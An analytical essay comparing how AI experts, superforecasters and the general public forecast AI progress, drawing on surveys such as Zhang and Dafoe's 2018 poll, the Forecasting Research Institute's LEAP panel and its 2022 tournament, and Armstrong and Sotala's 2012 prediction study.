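If technical knowledge makes forecasts of AI more accurate, experts should do better than the general public on the same questions. Most of those questions haven't resolved yet, so researchers have mainly compared the two groups' forecasts with each other. These comparisons have given contradictory results. In 2018 the American public expected very capable AI decades before researchers did, but in recent surveys the public has expected slower progress than experts do.

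### A public that expected AI soon

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human can today. Respondents estimated the chance that such machines would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068 (chapter *High-level machine intelligence*). Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the method that Grace and colleagues had applied to AI researchers' forecasts in 2016. The combined public forecast reached a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

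The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines that are better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains a 35-year gap. They cite a 2017 pilot survey in which another group of Americans gave median probabilities of 44% by 2027 and 83% by 2067. But the pilot question was about computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is no stricter than the main survey's definition, so the results can't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question.

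*Forecasting AI Progress*, a late-2019 survey of researchers, provides a better check. It asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every" human task, and the researchers still gave 2060. The looser definition hardly changed their date, so the gap with the public was probably real.

It's less clear that the public had a firm expectation. Someone who has no idea when such machines will arrive might answer "about 50%" for the next ten years, then give higher numbers for 20 and 50 years because more time means a higher chance. Those answers produce an early date even though the person has no view that AI is close.

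Researchers' forecasts have since moved towards the public's, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. The public deserves only a little credit for its forecast, because people who expect every new technology to arrive soon would have given the same answer.

### A public that expects slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions in its monthly panel, LEAP. The first three rows below come from Murphy and colleagues' report on the 2025 surveys, and the last two come from the institute's spring 2026 survey.

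| Median forecast, except where noted | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath (Tiers 1 to 3) by 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| Share of US working hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| Average chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of the printing press | 22% | 32% |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Year in which that horizon reaches eight hours | 2037 | 2030 |

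The medians make experts and the public look further apart than they are. On questions where a higher or lower answer clearly means faster progress, Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. This seems to mean that the expert would expect faster progress about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Many members of the public therefore expect faster progress than many experts.

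The public's two answers about time horizons don't fit together. A forecast of three hours by December 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April, meant one doubling in about eight months. Going from three hours to eight takes

log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 1.4 doublings

and the public's median answer spreads these over about ten years, or one doubling every seven years. Progress would have to become roughly ten times slower at the start of 2027. The experts' answers also implied a slowdown, but a much smaller one.

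The public's forecast for 2026 has already proved too low, because the Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. The experts' forecast was higher than that, which is a small point in their favour. The best systems have improved so much on FrontierMath since 2025 that both groups' median forecasts will probably prove too low, in which case the public's would be less accurate.

Experts have also revised their views more than the public has. Between 2025 and 2026, the public's average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.18 to 7.25 on the institute's ten-level scale. The experts' average rose about three times as much, so the gap between the two groups grew. The larger revision seems justified in this case, because most of the news since the first survey had been of faster progress.

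### Who counts as the public

LEAP's public sample is unusual. Murphy and colleagues first invited about 2,600 people from CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid survey participants. These people had been highly engaged in the institute's earlier projects, which took a lot of effort over several weeks. The researchers then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school. About 1,400 people took part.

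Murphy and colleagues then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and political party. If older Republicans made up 5% of the sample but 15% of the population, for example, each of their answers would count three times. Weighting corrects the balance between groups, but it can't make up for the absence of people who would have refused to spend weeks on forecasting projects.

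LEAP's public participants probably follow the news more closely and answer more carefully than Americans in general. A more typical sample might be further from the experts, or its answers might just be more scattered. The public samples in LEAP and the 2018 survey contain different kinds of people, which could explain some of the change.

### Why the gap changed direction

The experts' change of mind can't by itself explain the reversal, because their most recent forecast is still 16 years later than the public's forecast of 2026. So either the public has become more doubtful or the surveys measure different things.

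The public may well have become more doubtful between 2018 and 2025. Most people in 2018 had to imagine a capable chatbot because they had never talked to one, but by 2025 many had used one at work and seen it make a silly mistake. This is a guess, because LEAP did not repeat Zhang and Dafoe's question.

The form of the questions seems a better explanation. Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents a definition and a scale of probabilities. LEAP gives participants background information and past results for each question. For FrontierMath, they learned that the best model had solved 19% of the problems by April 2025. Someone who knows nothing else about benchmarks might add a reasonable amount to that 19%, while an expert who remembers scores on other benchmarks rising from 20% to 90% in a few years may add much more.

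This would also explain why the public and experts give similar forecasts for the end of 2026 but differ by seven years on the date of the eight-hour horizon. Starting from the latest figure works well over eight months, but badly over several years if growth is exponential.

AI researchers and the public can give very similar forecasts when there is no measured trend to know about. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports estimates from AI researchers and the American public of the chance that AI will have subjective experience. In one set of estimates, both groups put the chance by 2100 at about 71%. There is no benchmark for subjective experience, so researchers have no past scores that could lead them to a different answer.

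A survey could test this explanation cheaply by asking experts and laypeople both kinds of question and showing the past results to only half of each group. If the gap between the two groups' FrontierMath forecasts is much larger among those who see the results, the experts' advantage comes mainly from reading trends better.

### The public in the 2022 tournament

Researchers need resolved questions to find out who forecasts better, and not just who expects more progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. The institute reports that the public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which in a normal distribution is the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

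Superforecasters had no special knowledge of most of the topics and were about as accurate as the experts, so subject knowledge can't be the main reason for the public's gap. A good part of it may come from how people use small probabilities. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. On such a question, a forecaster who says 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who says 20% gets 0.04. Someone who says 20% to mean "probably not" will therefore score worse on each of these questions than someone who says 1%, even if both have the same information.

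The 1.82 figure covers all the topics, including hydrogen prices and bioweapons, so it is little evidence of how accurate forecasts about AI were. Since experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, a member of the public with the expectations of 2018 could have beaten both on the AI questions while doing very badly on everything else. It would be useful to know how often that happened.

### Comparing people with different technical knowledge

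Experts differ from the public in many ways besides technical knowledge, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge. A better comparison is between people who are alike in most ways but differ in how much they know about computing.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey allows a rough version of this. It included 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering.

| Average probability of high-level machine intelligence | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
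|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science or engineering degree | 48% | 67% | 69% |
| No such degree | 55% | 71% | 81% |

People with technical degrees were more doubtful, especially about the 50-year forecast. But their forecasts were much closer to those of the rest of the public than to the researchers' forecast, which didn't reach 50% until 2061. Many of the people with technical degrees were presumably engineers who had never worked on AI. The comparison suggests that general technical education changed forecasts only a little in 2018, and it can't show whether the change was an improvement.

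By contrast, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, found that more educated people were more likely to belong to a group with optimistic expectations of AI, and that education was the strongest predictor of belonging to it. However, general education isn't the same as technical knowledge, and being optimistic about AI's effects isn't the same as being accurate.

LEAP allows a cleaner comparison among its experts, who include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between these groups' forecasts were small and rarely significant.

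If two groups give the same spread of answers to a question, they will get the same average score on it, whatever happens. So if the computer scientists' forecasts are nearly the same as the economists', we can tell before 2030 that their extra technical knowledge can't make them much more accurate on these questions. In METR's trial with programmers, economists and machine-learning researchers also made almost the same wrong prediction about how much time AI would save.

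This comparison could miss an effect of technical knowledge for two reasons. First, the groups are small. With 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.47 standard deviations, so a smaller one could easily exist. Second, the economists may already know the few technical facts that matter for a forecast, such as how fast benchmark scores tend to rise, because many of them study AI and all of them see the same background information before answering.

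The LEAP result suggests that people who already follow AI closely gain little from knowing how to build it, but it doesn't show that people who know nothing about AI would gain little from learning the basics.

### Effort and forecasting skill

Experts may also do better because they try harder. In LEAP's first three surveys, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. Pay doesn't explain this pattern, because superforecasters spent twice as long as experts for half the money. Experts get about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and the public $8. Superforecasters also wrote more than experts: 47% of their explanations exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of experts' explanations.

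If careless answers were making the public underestimate the pace of AI progress, careful members of the public should expect faster progress. Murphy and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing some people's accuracy scores from other studies with their LEAP forecasts. The correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, so past accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation in forecasts (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

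The direction also depended on the subject. Less accurate people expected faster progress on questions about drug discovery, electricity use, driverless taxis and a famous maths prize, while more accurate people expected more growth in AI investment and AI companions. So a lack of forecasting skill is a poor explanation of why the public expects slower progress than experts. If anything, better forecasters among the public were slightly more cautious about what AI would achieve, as superforecasters have been.

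This doesn't show which forecasts will be right. The accuracy scores came from other studies, and someone who did well on those questions might be no better than average at forecasting AI.

There is stronger evidence that people can learn forecasting itself. In the IARPA tournament that produced most of the superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. The course encouraged habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Chang, Chen and colleagues report in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to between 0.178 and 0.188.

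The gain was modest but took very little training. It was measured in a randomised experiment, whereas none of the comparisons of experts with the public were randomised. The course taught no geopolitics, so people improved by making better use of what they already knew or could look up.

It's uncertain how well this would work for AI. Starting from past frequencies helps when the future resembles the past, as it usually does in geopolitics. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were far better at this than the experts, yet they gave lower probabilities to what AI went on to achieve. Perhaps they compared AI with technologies that had developed more slowly. The same habit could have helped them if they had started from the recent trend in AI instead. A course for AI forecasters would need to teach people how to choose between these starting points.

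### Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet

For years, people who thought AI experts had no special insight into timelines could cite *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that the 62 from experts looked just like the 33 from non-experts. In both groups, a large share put AI between 16 and 25 years away (21 of the 62 and 13 of the 33). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

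The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have a column for how each prediction was made, where exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority". Someone had apparently read this as "this person is an expert", when it meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement.

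An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons for a date would therefore have counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated a researcher's opinion could have counted as an expert. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the finding rests on an error.

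Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. "AGI researchers" here means people who work specifically on AGI.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, and the people with no connection to the field were the most doubtful. But the percentages in the last row would fit a group of only eight predictions, with one for 10 to 25 years and four for more than 75. The people in that row had also chosen to publish a prediction, so they weren't a sample of the general public and their answers don't contradict the 2018 survey.

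The error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's other argument, which is about the kind of task experts do well. Research on expert judgement suggests that people become good at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI does so only a few times in a career and may not learn the answer before retiring. Experts can improve their chances by breaking the problem into parts or making short-term predictions along the way, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many hadn't.

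This argument seems right, and it implies that expertise should help more in predicting next year's benchmark scores than in predicting the date of AGI. The experts' lead over superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions fits this, but it is weak support because it rests on four related results. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a similar problem with using forecasting tournaments to study extreme risks, since feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

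### Whether being close to AI can mislead

Experts could also be worse forecasters in some ways because they work on AI. One possible reason is selection, since people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to enter the field. Suppose that half of 1,000 students believe human-level AI is 20 years away and the other half believe it is 80 years away. If 10% of the first half and 2% of the second go into AI research, the field gets 50 people who expect AI soon and 10 who don't. In a survey, five in six of these researchers would say they expect AI soon, though none of them got this belief from their research.

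AI Impacts thought that published AI predictions, taken together, were probably too early, on the order of decades, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to join the field and then to be surveyed. Of the 41 predictions it counted that were made since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Most of the surveys it knew of also targeted researchers.

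AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers three explanations. AGI researchers might have entered the field because they were already optimistic, they might underestimate how long their own projects will take, or they might have relevant knowledge that other researchers lack. All three would produce similar graphs, so we can't tell which is right from the predictions alone.

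Results since then count somewhat against selection as the main influence. If researchers were badly biased towards early dates, AI should have progressed more slowly than they predicted, but it has mostly beaten their forecasts of benchmark scores. There may still be a selection effect that is outweighed by a larger error in the other direction. Selection could also matter more for forecasts of AI's effects on the world, which experts have more often overestimated.

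In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, one of the later LEAP surveys, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public and the superforecasters expected AI progress to make a smaller difference. Many forecasters explained that these deaths persist because of poverty and weak health systems, which better drugs alone won't fix. The experts may understand better what AI could do for medicine, or, like Hinton with radiologists, they may be thinking more about the technology than about the clinics that would use it.

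LEAP offers little evidence that commercial interest, another common reason for distrusting experts, affects everyone in the industry. If it did, AI company staff should expect faster progress than economists and policy specialists, but the differences were small. LEAP's participants also have less to gain from exaggeration than a chief executive speaking to investors, because the institute offers prizes for accuracy. This evidence is weakened by the low response from people at the top AI laboratories, who made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. Weighting raised their share to 16%, but those who didn't respond may hold different views.

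The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how certainty about a technology varies with distance from the technical work in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. The people who build a technology know its flaws and are fairly uncertain about it. People who are committed to the technology but don't do the technical work tend to be the most confident, and opponents are the most uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips at the middle group.

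Applied to AI, this would mean that an engineer who has checked a benchmark's faulty questions trusts its scores less than a consultant who sells AI to hospitals does, which sounds plausible. The trough describes confidence, not accuracy or optimism, so an engineer who is unsure about this year's scores may still expect huge progress by 2030. LEAP could test the idea, because its respondents give a range as well as a best guess on many questions. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, people who use or promote AI should give narrower ranges than people who build it, and the actual outcomes should fall outside their ranges more often.

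### How to test technical knowledge directly

None of the studies above randomly assigned some people to learn about AI and then scored their AI forecasts, so any difference between experts and the public could come from knowledge, effort, numeracy or the kind of person who takes an interest in AI.

A good trial would have four groups. One would take a technical course on how AI systems learn and how developers test them, another would take a course in forecasting like the Good Judgment Project's, a third would take both, and the last would do something unrelated of the same length. Everyone would see the same past results for each question, so that people who took the technical course couldn't do better just because they had learned the latest scores. Before the courses, participants would take tests of AI literacy and numeracy and say how closely they follow news about AI.

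A trial with as many people as LEAP's public panel would be large enough to detect a moderate effect. If 700 people took the technical course, with or without the other course, and 700 did not, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1, it would need more than 3,000 people in total.

The choice of questions would matter as much as the number of people. In the 2022 tournament, anyone who simply expected more of AI would have scored better on all four AI results, so a course that made people more excited about AI would have looked like a success. Similarly, the short text for Estonian pupils would have looked better if ChatGPT had been wrong every time. The trial would therefore need some questions where AI is likely to fall short of expectations and some where it is likely to exceed them,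 covering products, jobs and regulation as well as benchmarks. If the technical course helped, people who took it should raise their forecasts for events that happen and lower them for events that don't.
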